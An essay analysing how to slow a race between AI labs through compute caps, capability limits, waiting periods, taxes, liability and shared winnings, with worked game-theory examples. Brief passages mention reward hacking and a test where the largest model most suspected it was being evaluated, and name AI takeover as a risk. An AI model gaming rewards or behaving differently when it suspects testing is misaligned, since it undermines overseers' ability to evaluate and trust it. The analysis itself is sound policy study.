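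In the contest, the regulator might issue 30 permits, each allowing a dollar of spending. The three contestants together net only $60 when they compete, but one who bought all the permits would win the $90 while spending almost nothing on the contest itself. The buyer could pay each rival the $20 that rival would have netted by competing, leave nearly all the permits unused and keep about $50. All three contestants might welcome that deal, but if the prize were the market for AI, customers would be left with one supplier.

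Smaller purchases can also hurt a rival outside the deal. Suppose a contestant's chance of winning depends on the square of its spending, so a lead counts for more than in the original contest. If A buys five permits from B, A spends 15, B spends 5 and C still spends 10. A's net winnings rise from 20 to about 43, B's fall to about 1, and C's fall to about 16. A gains more than B loses, so they can agree on a price, partly at C's expense. A regulator who thinks AI is this kind of contest should ban trading or limit how many permits one lab can hold.

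Trading can be a mistake in a commons too, if some users do more damage than others per unit of compute. For example, the three labs with yearly failure rates of 4, 2 and 6 percent might have equal compute, with each lab's risk proportional to how much it uses. If the 2 percent lab sold half its allowance to the 6 percent lab, total compute would stay the same, but the sum of the risks would rise from 12 to 14 percent.

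### Halibut and battleships

Alaska's halibut fishery shows how much a cap's design matters. For years regulators limited the total catch and closed the season when the boats reached the limit. This protected the fish but gave every crew a reason to catch them first. By the early 1990s the season in the main areas had shrunk to two or three openings a year, most of them a day long. In 1995 the regulators gave each owner a tradable percentage of the catch. Hurrying no longer won anyone a larger share, and the season grew to about eight months. The rules also limit how much quota one owner can hold.

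The total cap alone had turned a commons into a contest. A cap on the AI industry's compute would do the same if labs could claim that compute first come, first served.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best-known attempt to cap a positional race. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The three largest navies scrapped old battleships and cancelled most of the new ones they had planned. Because they all gave up ships together, none lost its rank. The treaty also barred signatories from selling or giving warships to another navy, since that would have changed the ratios.

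The battleship limits lasted until the end of 1936, after Japan withdrew. But the treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each without limiting their number. All five navies were soon building cruisers of almost exactly that size. Britain, the United States and Japan didn't cap their cruiser fleets until 1930.

This kind of substitution often does little harm in a commons. A crew that gives up halibut for a more plentiful fish has done what the regulators wanted. In a positional race, rivals shift their effort to whatever else affects the ranking and can end up spending as much as before.

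### Who gives up more

Rivals rarely start level, so they also have to agree on how to share the cut. Suppose three contestants competing for the $90 spend 30, 20 and 10. Two different rules would halve their total spending:

| | No cap | Ceiling of 10 each | Everyone halves spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 50% chance, nets 15 | 33% chance, nets 20 | 50% chance, nets 30 |
| Middle | 33% chance, nets 10 | 33% chance, nets 20 | 33% chance, nets 20 |
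| Last | 17% chance, nets 5 | 33% chance, nets 20 | 17% chance, nets 10 |

Each contestant does better under either rule than with no cap. The leader prefers the proportional cut, the last contestant prefers the equal ceiling, and the middle one has no preference. A leader that cares more about winning than about money, as a government might, could reject the equal ceiling. Laggards may resent a proportional cut just as much. Japan, for example, wanted 70 percent of the American battleship tonnage and got 60, and its navy never accepted the ratio.

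A third possibility is to delay everyone equally. Suppose one lab is 12 months from some level of capability and its rival is 15 months away. The lead stays at three months if both wait a year, but if both work at half speed, they need 24 and 30 months, and the lead doubles to six. In Gan's baseline, where a month's head start multiplies a lab's odds by about 1.08, that would raise the leader's chance against this one rival from 56 to 61 percent. A proportional cut in speed therefore preserves the ranking but helps the leader a little. A ceiling on capability hurts the leader, which has to wait there while its rival catches up.

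Between countries, the choice of what to measure matters even more. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is its roughly ninefold lead in AI compute, rather than its few months' lead in research. An equal ceiling on compute would eliminate that advantage, while halving both countries' compute would keep the ratio at nine to one. If American labs slowed their research but kept their chips running for customers, the United States might lose some of its research lead but would keep the chips. The AI Futures Project adds that slower American labs would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

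### What a limit on training runs would miss

Chips, like battleships, are large investments that outsiders can count. The simplest compute limit would cap the number of operations a lab may use to train one model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use 10^26 operations as a threshold for extra safety duties, though not as a ceiling. About 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of peak speed would do that many operations in 100 days.

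Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that weaken the case for such a ceiling. Kaplan wrote that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to a Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer with no limit on its internal research might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one training run.

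A ceiling of 10^26 would therefore have allowed most of the year's Claude models, but it might have stopped the largest. Replying to backslashN in a LessWrong discussion of the figures, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more.

Even a compute ceiling that blocked today's best models would soon allow equally capable ones. Goldstein and Salib estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability halves every eight months. If the number of operations needed falls at the same rate, a fixed ceiling allows the equivalent of twice as much training after eight months and eight times as much after two years. To keep capability from rising, a regulator would then have to halve the ceiling every eight months, or more often if AI speeds up the research.

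Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for safety duties from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOPs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says relying on 10^26 alone left the July break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At the same rate of progress, a tenfold cut would gain about 27 months. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

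### Limiting all of a lab's compute

A limit on one training run also doesn't cover the compute that labs use for experiments and for generating data. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a limit on all the compute a lab owns would be harder to get around with better algorithms. It would also be less targeted, because labs use the same chips to serve customers. In the payoff formula, much of that service falls under b(x), the part of a lab's progress that gives it no reason to go too fast.

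Better algorithms weaken this limit too, if some developers are not covered by it. A training run of 10^25 operations needs only about 3,000 H100s for 100 days, and backslashN worries that agreements based on monitoring large clusters would miss many of the places where someone could train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities turn out to need.

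Another difficulty is that a lab with less compute has to decide what to cut. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that limiting each firm's resources always delays AGI. But the limit can either raise or lower the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe when it does arrive, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. Above that number, firms keep racing even though they expect to lose by achieving AGI.

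A compute limit could backfire by leading firms to put a smaller share of their resources into safety. Suppose, in a simplified race, that the danger depends on how each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When a limit slows the whole race, each firm's split between the two has a larger effect on when AGI arrives. If there are only a few firms, each expects to gain from AGI and wants it early, so the limit leads each to put a larger share into speed. The limit has the opposite effect if there are many firms, because each then expects to lose and wants AGI late. This reasoning suggests that a limit on total compute is most likely to backfire when only a few labs are racing and they are optimistic about the result. Even then, the delay might be worthwhile if it gave people outside the labs more time to prepare.

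### Limiting the share that goes to research

A rule can remove that choice by directly limiting capabilities research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs disclose how they use their compute, that outside auditors check the figures, and that labs then cut the share used for improving capabilities. In its example, that share falls from about 66 percent to 20 percent, and the share used for serving customers rises from 19 percent to 51 percent.

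Gan's labs choose this quantity. If quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, cutting the share from 66 to 20 percent would slow research to about 55 percent of its former speed. In a post presenting the proposal, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway period of AI improving AI, by about a year. A rough check gives a similar figure. If a lab's compute doubles every six months, 15 percent of it will equal today's 66 percent in about 13 months. A fixed share therefore delays the growth of research but doesn't stop it. Larsen and Dean expect a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to reach a more durable agreement.

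Because every lab keeps the same percentage, the ranking by research compute doesn't change. But labs could compete instead on their total number of chips. Under a 15 percent cap, a lab that wants one more chip for research has to acquire nearly seven and find other work for the rest. This helps by making racing more expensive, but it also favours labs with businesses large enough to use the other chips.

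The harder problem is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would also rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. They want a definition that holds up even when companies relabel their projects to get around it. A strict definition keeps companies from shifting capabilities research into uncapped work, but some useful safety research then has to compete for the same 15 percent.

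### Limiting capability itself

If labs can substitute for any input that is capped, a regulator could try to limit the result instead. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss means a better model. Labs would promise not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

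Labs might have to choose the first limit quickly. OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and 机器之心 reports that an unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732 in November. At the recent rate of about 0.156 a year, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in under three months.

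A single limit would also need a common measure. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes Anthropic's loss per token look lower.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on Anthropic's general capability index, while o3 scored 149. A limit between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

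Labs under such a limit would probably put their effort into whatever it left out, as the navies did. Kaplan thinks they would train smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic has preliminary evidence for this. In its automated tests of four models given the same later training, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, but the largest was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested.

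A limit on the finished model's capabilities covers both stages of training. It is also harder to cheat, because customers notice a weak product but don't pay for a low loss. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes limits of this type among five principles for legislation. According to *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), they would block a lab from training or deploying a model above a capability threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match.

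That makes the limit conditional. A leader with good safeguards can go past it, while a laggard that catches up in capability still can't pass it without doing the safety work. If the test is sound, labs have a new reason to compete on safety. The weakness is that a lab can measure a finished model's abilities only after training it, and by then the lab may already be using the model for research.

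### Amodei's speed limit

Another of Amodei's principles deals with that gap through what he calls a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a lab would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait.

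The wait slows a lab by less than its full length, because the lab carries on with its previous model. If the new model would make research k times as fast, a wait of W days costs

W × (1 − 1/k)

days of progress. When k is 1.5, a 14-day wait costs about 5 days and a 90-day wait costs 30. When k is 10, they cost about 13 and 81. The rule therefore does little while each model is only modestly better at research than the last. It matters most if self-improvement takes off.

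Even then, 14 days is very short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes six more generations of Claude after the takeoff begins. Six 14-day waits would total at most 84 days, and six 90-day waits about a year and a half.

If the speed limit binds every lab, it should roughly preserve the gaps between them, because it delays them all equally. It also avoids a fixed limit on the number of operations, which better algorithms would make obsolete. But labs could still advance in steps too small to count as significant. And if the speed limit covered only a lab's own use of its models, a rival could buy access to a newly released model and use it for research while its maker still had to wait.

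elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge a cap on research compute to be about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would use both, because the cap slows research immediately while the waiting period helps more in the long run. Either rule requires inspectors to know what a lab's chips are doing. As Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out, a lab could otherwise break a waiting period on chips that nobody was monitoring.

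## Would taxes, liability or sharing the prize work?

Unlike a cap, which limits how much racing there can be, a tax raises the price of racing and lets each racer decide how much to do. Economists call it a Pigouvian tax if it equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others.

In the fishery, the three fishermen earn the most in total when each puts in 2 units of effort. One more unit from any of them would reduce the other two's combined earnings by 4. If the government charges 4 per unit, a fisherman who puts in x earns x(8 − X), where X is the total effort. When the others put in 2 each, he earns x(4 − x), which is largest when x is 2. The charge therefore reduces fishing from 3 units each to 2.

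The tax alone leaves each fisherman worse off, with 4 instead of the 9 he made when they were overfishing. But the government collects 24 in tax, and if it gives 8 back to each fisherman regardless of how much he fishes, each ends up with 12, as under a cap.

In the contest for $90, suppose the government charges a tax of one dollar for every dollar spent on effort. Each contestant then spends $10 on effort instead of $20, pays $10 in tax, and still has a one-in-three chance of winning. Each nets $10 on average, as before. The total wasted on effort falls from $60 to $30, and the other $30 goes to the government.

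A charge above 4 would cut fishing too far, but no charge would cut effort too far in the contest. At a charge of $3 per dollar of effort, each contestant spends $5 on effort, pays $15 in tax and still nets $10. At any charge t, an extra dollar of effort costs the other two contestants a total of 1 + t dollars, which is always $1 more than the tax on it.

AI research, unlike effort in the contest, produces something useful, so the right charge is finite. Gan doesn't calculate this charge, but it can be derived from the formulas. In the baseline, a lab gains 2.75 percent of its expected payoff by arriving a month sooner. To make three competing labs choose the speed that is best for them jointly, the charge would have to take away about 2.67 percent of that payoff for each month saved. About 2.5 percentage points would offset the contest and 0.17 the hazard externality. For a lab with an expected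 payoff of $1 trillion, the charge would be about $27 billion for each month saved.

### Who has to pay it

Taxing every lab in the same way doesn't change the odds of winning if the labs are evenly matched. If they aren't, the effect depends on the form of the tax. Suppose there are two labs, and the first pays $1 for a unit of compute that costs the second $2. In this kind of contest, the first lab has a 67 percent chance of winning. A 100 percent tax on spending doubles both labs' costs and leaves that chance unchanged. A flat tax of $1 per unit raises their costs to $2 and $3, and the first lab's chance falls to 60 percent.

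The larger problem is a racer who doesn't pay. If one fisherman escapes the charge of 4, he puts in 5 units and the other two put in 1 each. He earns 25 while the others earn 1 each after paying the charge, which is unfair. But total fishing is 7, close to the best total of 6, so the charge still prevents most of the overfishing.

If one contestant escapes the dollar-for-dollar charge, it spends $21.60 and the others spend $7.20 each. Total spending falls from $60 to $36, but the untaxed contestant's chance of winning rises from 33 to 60 percent. It nets about $32, and the others net less than $4 each. A government that cares whether its own labs lead would not keep such a tax for long. Albrecht (*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, 2026) expects that if the United States alone taxed computing, training would move to Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere else with cheap electricity and low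 taxes.

### A charge or a cap?

A regulator who knew exactly how labs would respond could get the same speed with a tax or a cap. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the regulator doesn't know. A cap is better if, as activity increases, the damage from one more unit rises faster than the benefit of one more unit falls. Otherwise, a tax is at least as good.

Suppose the labs, treated as a group, gain a − q from one more unit of speed when they are going at speed q. The regulator's best guess for a is 10, but the true value is equally likely to be 8 or 12. A cap of 6 gives a speed of 6 in both cases. A charge of 4 per unit of speed gives a speed of 4 if a is 8, and a speed of 8 if a is 12.

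| Average loss compared with the ideal speed | Cap of 6 | Charge of 4 | Charge of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit of speed does 4 of damage | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| No damage up to 6, then 20 per unit | 0 | 18 | 8 |

The charge lets labs go faster when speed is worth more to them, which works well if damage rises steadily with speed. But this flexibility is a problem if damage jumps past a threshold, because labs that value speed highly will pay the charge and cross it. The regulator could prevent this by raising the charge to 6, but that would slow the labs far too much if *a* turned out to be 8.

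Fudenberg and Koh's model has a threshold like this, since danger begins once the leader passes the level that safety work can handle. Gan's model is smoother, with the value of one more month of delay rising from 0.25 percent in a 69-month takeoff to 8.3 percent in an 18-month one. If nobody knows where the threshold is, the expected damage also rises more gradually, which weakens the case for a cap. A cap would still be the better choice in the example above if the threshold could be anywhere between 4 and 8.

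### The 2026 argument over taxing AI

Politicians and economists have argued a lot this year about taxing AI, but mostly about jobs and government revenue, not racing. *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Michel, 2026) lists some of the people calling for AI companies to pay more. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, wants a tax on computing power, which the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson called a sensible way to slow automation. Trump wants AI companies to "give something back to the public".

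The most detailed proposal is a token tax, a surcharge on the tokens a model processes for a customer. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) sets out a research agenda for it. At a rate of 10 percent, a provider that billed $1 would owe 10 cents. Only final consumers' use would count, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. Cloud companies would check the token counts. If that failed, the fallback would be a standard rate based on average use, or direct inspection of the model's workings. The tax would go to the country where people use the AI, which would help countries that have no AI companies of their own.

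A token tax would be a poor way to slow a race. It falls on serving customers, which is the use of compute that Dean and Larsen's pacing plan would expand, and it exempts training and internal research. It might slow labs slightly by making it less profitable to win customers. Irwin and colleagues count a token tax's low risk to innovation as an advantage, and they rate a tax on computing operations as high-risk. Someone who wanted to slow capabilities research would choose the tax on computing operations because of that risk.

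Albrecht argues against a compute tax, starting from the standard economic result that governments should tax what consumers buy rather than the inputs used to make it. Computing is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so taxing it raises costs at every later stage of production. Data centres are also capital, and Albrecht argues that taxing capital that can easily move mostly lowers wages. The tax would also raise limited revenue. Michel notes that even a 100 percent tax on a projected $1.4 trillion of AI spending wouldn't cover the US federal deficit.

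These are good objections to a tax meant to raise money. They matter less for a tax meant to correct a harm, which would work best if labs cut back and paid little. Albrecht considers this second kind of tax, but replies that computing may do more good than harm to third parties, in which case the government should subsidise it. He is also wary of arguments from externalities, because people can assert whatever externality suits them. But the harm from racing comes from capabilities research at the frontier, not from computing in general, so the tax would fall on the compute that labs use for that research.

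That runs into another of Albrecht's objections, which is harder to answer. Legislators would have to define the taxable compute, and companies would relabel their work to avoid the tax. A cap on research compute has the same problem.

### Kashdan and Klein against Frank

Economists had already argued about taxing positional spending in general. Frank compares it to pollution and wants to charge for it in the same way, letting people decide how much to cut. Frank prefers a steeply progressive tax on consumption. McClure and Lee (2024), in *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*, quote Frank as calling the revenue "money for nothing", which is literally true in the contest example.

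Kashdan and Klein (2006), in *Assume the Positional*, accept that positional goods are scarce but think Frank overstates the case for government action. They argue that Frank has to assume several doubtful things:

- comparisons of happiness over time are informative;
- winner-take-all markets are widespread;
- people won't find voluntary ways to limit the waste;
- leisure and government activity are much less positional than the spending Frank would tax.

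They also say that Frank ignores how governments themselves go wrong, and that whoever proposes coercion should bear the burden of proof.

The point about happiness hardly matters for labs, because they lose customers when they fall behind, whether or not that makes anyone unhappy, but the other points do matter. The market for AI models has several large prizes rather than one, which reduces the waste. If a tax covered only compute, labs could compete for researchers instead. And a government that wants its own companies to win the race has a motive to tax them lightly.

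Frank (2006) replied in *Taking Libertarian Concerns Seriously*. McClure and Lee quote the part about growth, where Frank says a consumption tax would move spending towards investment without reducing the total. He argues that this would make more money available for research, so innovation wouldn't slow down even in the short run.

That may be a good defence of the tax, but it makes the tax useless here, because labs race by investing in research, which Frank's tax would leave alone or even encourage.

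McClure and Lee object that spending on today's luxuries helps fund tomorrow's necessities. Ford's Model T cost $850 in 1909 and about $260 in 1924, and they think a luxury tax might have prevented that drop. The best AI models follow a similar path, because customers who pay high prices for them help fund research that later makes the same ability cheap. A tax on frontier AI would therefore deprive the public of some benefit, even if part of the race is wasteful.

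### Making labs liable

The remaining remedies change what labs win or lose. Liability is a commons remedy because it makes a lab pay for harm it causes, so the lab takes more of the shared danger into account. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 percent when labs take into account all the danger they pose to one another but still compete for the prize. Liability can also cover losses to people outside the labs.

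Tan calculates how large the liability would have to be in a race between two players to deploy AGI. In the earlier example, deployment costs 8, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe costs each player 90. A player would rather lead than follow once AI is worth more than 10. For the two together, deployment is worthwhile only above

(8 + 0.2 × 180)/0.8 = 55

Tan finds that the leader has to owe 180, twice what each player would lose, to raise the first threshold to the second. The liability has to cover both players' losses because, in Tan's race, a player's own loss doesn't deter it. A polluter normally needs to pay only for the harm to others, because it already takes its own into account. If outsiders would suffer too, the liability would also have to cover their losses.

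Less would still help. When AI is worth 20, a liability of 40 is enough to remove the advantage of leading.

Tan says that a liability of 180 eliminates the "suicide region", where players race although they expect a loss. Under Tan's formulas, the liability only moves the region. At a value of 55, a player expects to lose 18 whether it leads or follows, so a leader would still be racing at a loss. The liability prevents deployment that is bad for the two players together, counting the payment as a transfer, but each player might still prefer that nobody had started the race.

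Damages would be hard to collect, because no company could pay for a global catastrophe and nobody could sue after an extinction. Tan therefore proposes that labs put up collateral before they deploy, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. A lab that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose its collateral, even if nothing went wrong.

Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. But the 180 assumes that the leading lab pays only if its AI turns out to be unsafe, which is a one-in-five chance. A certain forfeit of 36 would deter the lab just as much. No lab could post even that share of the cost for the worst disasters, but one might be able to afford it for the survivable ones, where Tan expects liability to work best. A certain forfeit also amounts to a fine for skipping an inspection, so it works only as well as inspectors can recognise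 an unsafe model.

### Sharing the winnings

A windfall clause is a commitment to share extraordinary profits from AI. It reduces the prize for rank, so it is a remedy for a positional race and wouldn't help the fishermen. In the contest, taking half the winner's prize halves everyone's spending, as the dollar-for-dollar charge does. Whether the contestants would favor the clause depends on who gets the money.

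| | Each spends on the contest | Each nets | Public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Charge of $1 per dollar of effort | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Half the prize goes to the public | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Half the prize is split among the three | 10 | 20 | 0 |

Labs would prefer to share their profits with one another, but customers might not want them to, because companies that do so have less reason to compete on price and quality.

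In Tan's model, the follower gets a share S of the value of a safe AI. The share needed to bring the players' threshold up to the joint one is

S = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D)

where π is the chance that the AI is safe, D is each player's loss in a catastrophe and I is the cost of deployment. In the example, this is 18/44, or 41 percent. At a value of 55, leading and following are then both worth zero, so sharing does close the suicide region. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the necessary share would rise only to 45 percent, and it never exceeds half. The necessary liability would double to 360. Sharing is therefore the more practical of the two against very large disasters.

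Sharing the prize can go too far. With an equal split, the leader bears the deployment cost of 8 alone, so each player would rather let the other go first, however valuable the AI is. Tan sees sharing too much as a useful margin of safety when nobody knows the true danger. If the danger is small, that margin makes the public wait longer for useful AI.

Tan would combine sharing with liability, because a lab that expects total dominance may decide that dominance is worth forfeiting its collateral. But a promise to share is also weakest when total dominance is at stake. A court can make an ordinary company pay, but sharing by a country with a decisive military advantage would depend on its goodwill. Military superiority is also hard to divide, so windfall sharing suits the race between labs better than the race between states.

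### If every lab published everything

Gan's more radical remedy would remove both forces at once. Every lab would publish all its capability findings immediately, so all of them would work from one shared frontier. No lab could get ahead, and the prize would no longer reward speed.

A shared frontier also removes the hazard externality. One lab's research moves the other two forward as well, so the same effort brings that lab's own arrival forward by only a third as much as it would if the three worked separately. Each lab then gets a third of the benefit and bears a third of the danger, so it weighs the two as the group would, and the labs slow down as much as they would under a common rule.

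Gan says that real releases fall short of this. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start until it does. With Gan's contest sensitivity, a three-month delay would raise one lab's chance of winning from 33 to about 39 percent. Labs can also keep some research private, and each would want to, so publication would need policing, much as a cap does. The model also assumes that all the labs arrive together, but in practice a lab with more chips could use the shared findings sooner.

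Publication also creates dangers that Gan's model leaves out, because the model considers only the loss of control over AI. Published methods would also help someone who wants AI for a cyberattack or a weapon, and that person would need only one developer with poor safeguards to build a model from them. The findings would reach foreign rivals too. That might weaken a rival government's motive to race by narrowing the gap between first and second place, but the government whose labs published first would have to give up its lead before knowing whether this would happen.

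## Can labs slow down alone or by agreement?

Caps, taxes and prize sharing need a government to impose them or every lab to agree to them. A single lab can slow down without waiting for either, but how much that helps depends on how its rivals respond.

Suppose one fisherman in the fishery cuts his effort from 3 units to 2 and sticks to it. Each unit of effort now earns more, so the other two each raise their effort from 3 units to about 3.33. Total effort falls only from 9 units to 8.67, because the rivals undo two-thirds of the cut. The first fisherman's earnings fall from 9 to 6.7, while each rival's rise from 9 to 11.1.

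Suppose one contestant in the $90 contest cuts spending from $20 to $10. The other two raise theirs to about $21.70 each, which undoes about a third of the cut. The contestant who cut spending nets $6.85 instead of $10, and the others net nearly $15 each. Cutting back alone has more effect here than in the fishery because the others don't need to spend much more to beat a rival who is spending less.

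Neither example includes a catastrophe that would ruin everyone. Gan's model of three labs does, and in it rivals can respond to restraint by slowing down too. If one lab cuts research from 50 percent of its compute to 0.06 percent, the share that would be best for all three, the other two cut theirs to 35 percent. Each of them now has almost an even chance of the prize, so each has more to lose from a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A common rule would lower it to 6 percent, so one lab acting alone achieves 27 percent of the reduction that the rule would.

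Gan finds that when one of three labs slows down slightly, the other two also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times one lab's own business, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times as much.

Gan's formulas also show what restraint costs the lab. The payoffs below are multiples of the value of one lab's own business.

| | Restrained lab's expected payoff | Each rival's expected payoff | Chance of catastrophe |
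|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.48 | 0.48 | 75% |
| One lab cuts research to 10% | 0.47 | 0.67 | 68% |
| One lab cuts research to 0.06% | 0.38 | 1.02 | 57% |
| All three cut research to 0.06% | 1.58 | 1.58 | 6% |

Cutting research to 10 percent lowers the lab's expected payoff by only about 2 percent, because the greater chance of survival nearly makes up for the worse chance of winning. A lab that cared even slightly about people outside the industry might accept that. Cutting to 0.06 percent lowers its payoff by a fifth and more than doubles its rivals' payoff.

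### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and adopted the 14-day version of Amodei's proposed speed limit.

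The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), modelled the six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6 percent of the delay. The small effect is unsurprising, since Anthropic's researchers can keep working on smaller experiments and other labs can keep training.

In Gan's baseline, if all three labs arrived two and a half days later, the chance of survival would rise from 25 percent to about 25.2 percent. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining a year would take nearly 150 such delays.

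Amodei presents the November measures as evidence that Anthropic believes in the rules it wants governments to adopt. That could build trust in an assurance game, because giving up six weeks is more convincing than publishing an essay. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would not change what rivals do.

Amodei also expects good practices to spread through hiring. Anthropic asks new employees who joined because of some safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This probably works better for publishing risk reports than for delaying a new model, because a competitor would give up much more by copying a delay.

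### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay proposed going beyond lone restraint in three steps, not necessarily in strict order:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support because of competition law.
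3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and he would keep export controls on China while negotiating with it. He argues that coordination would give labs time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. This concern with relative position explains why he wants most of the slowing to come from the later steps.

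Other lab leaders responded quickly. Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Fudenberg and Koh note that Hassabis and Musk also expressed support. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

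Critics suspected the labs of protecting themselves. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under a plan from the company that is winning. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had just reported two consecutive profitable quarters. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits.

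The contest example gives these critics some support, because the contestants gain from halving their spending even though the contest involves no danger. If the AI race is positional, labs would profit from slowing down together even if their models were perfectly safe. Their enthusiasm for a joint slowdown is therefore weak evidence that the public would gain, though it doesn't show that the public would lose. For this reason, somebody other than the labs should decide how much to slow down, and the terms shouldn't keep new companies out.

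### What the White House accord leaves out

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 promised four layers of control. Gan lists them:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

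The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, although the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it is supposed to be "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the accord's text, turning the steps into law may make sense later.

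The government has since added deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for the internal controls due a month later.

Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because it has no terms on speed. Arriving a month sooner would still improve a lab's odds of winning the prize by as much as before. The audits could make labs put more effort into safety, but faster racing would again cancel some of the benefit. In the model, if every lab raised the share of compute it devotes to safety from 5 to 10 percent, labs would raise capability research from 50 to 59 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 67.5 percent.

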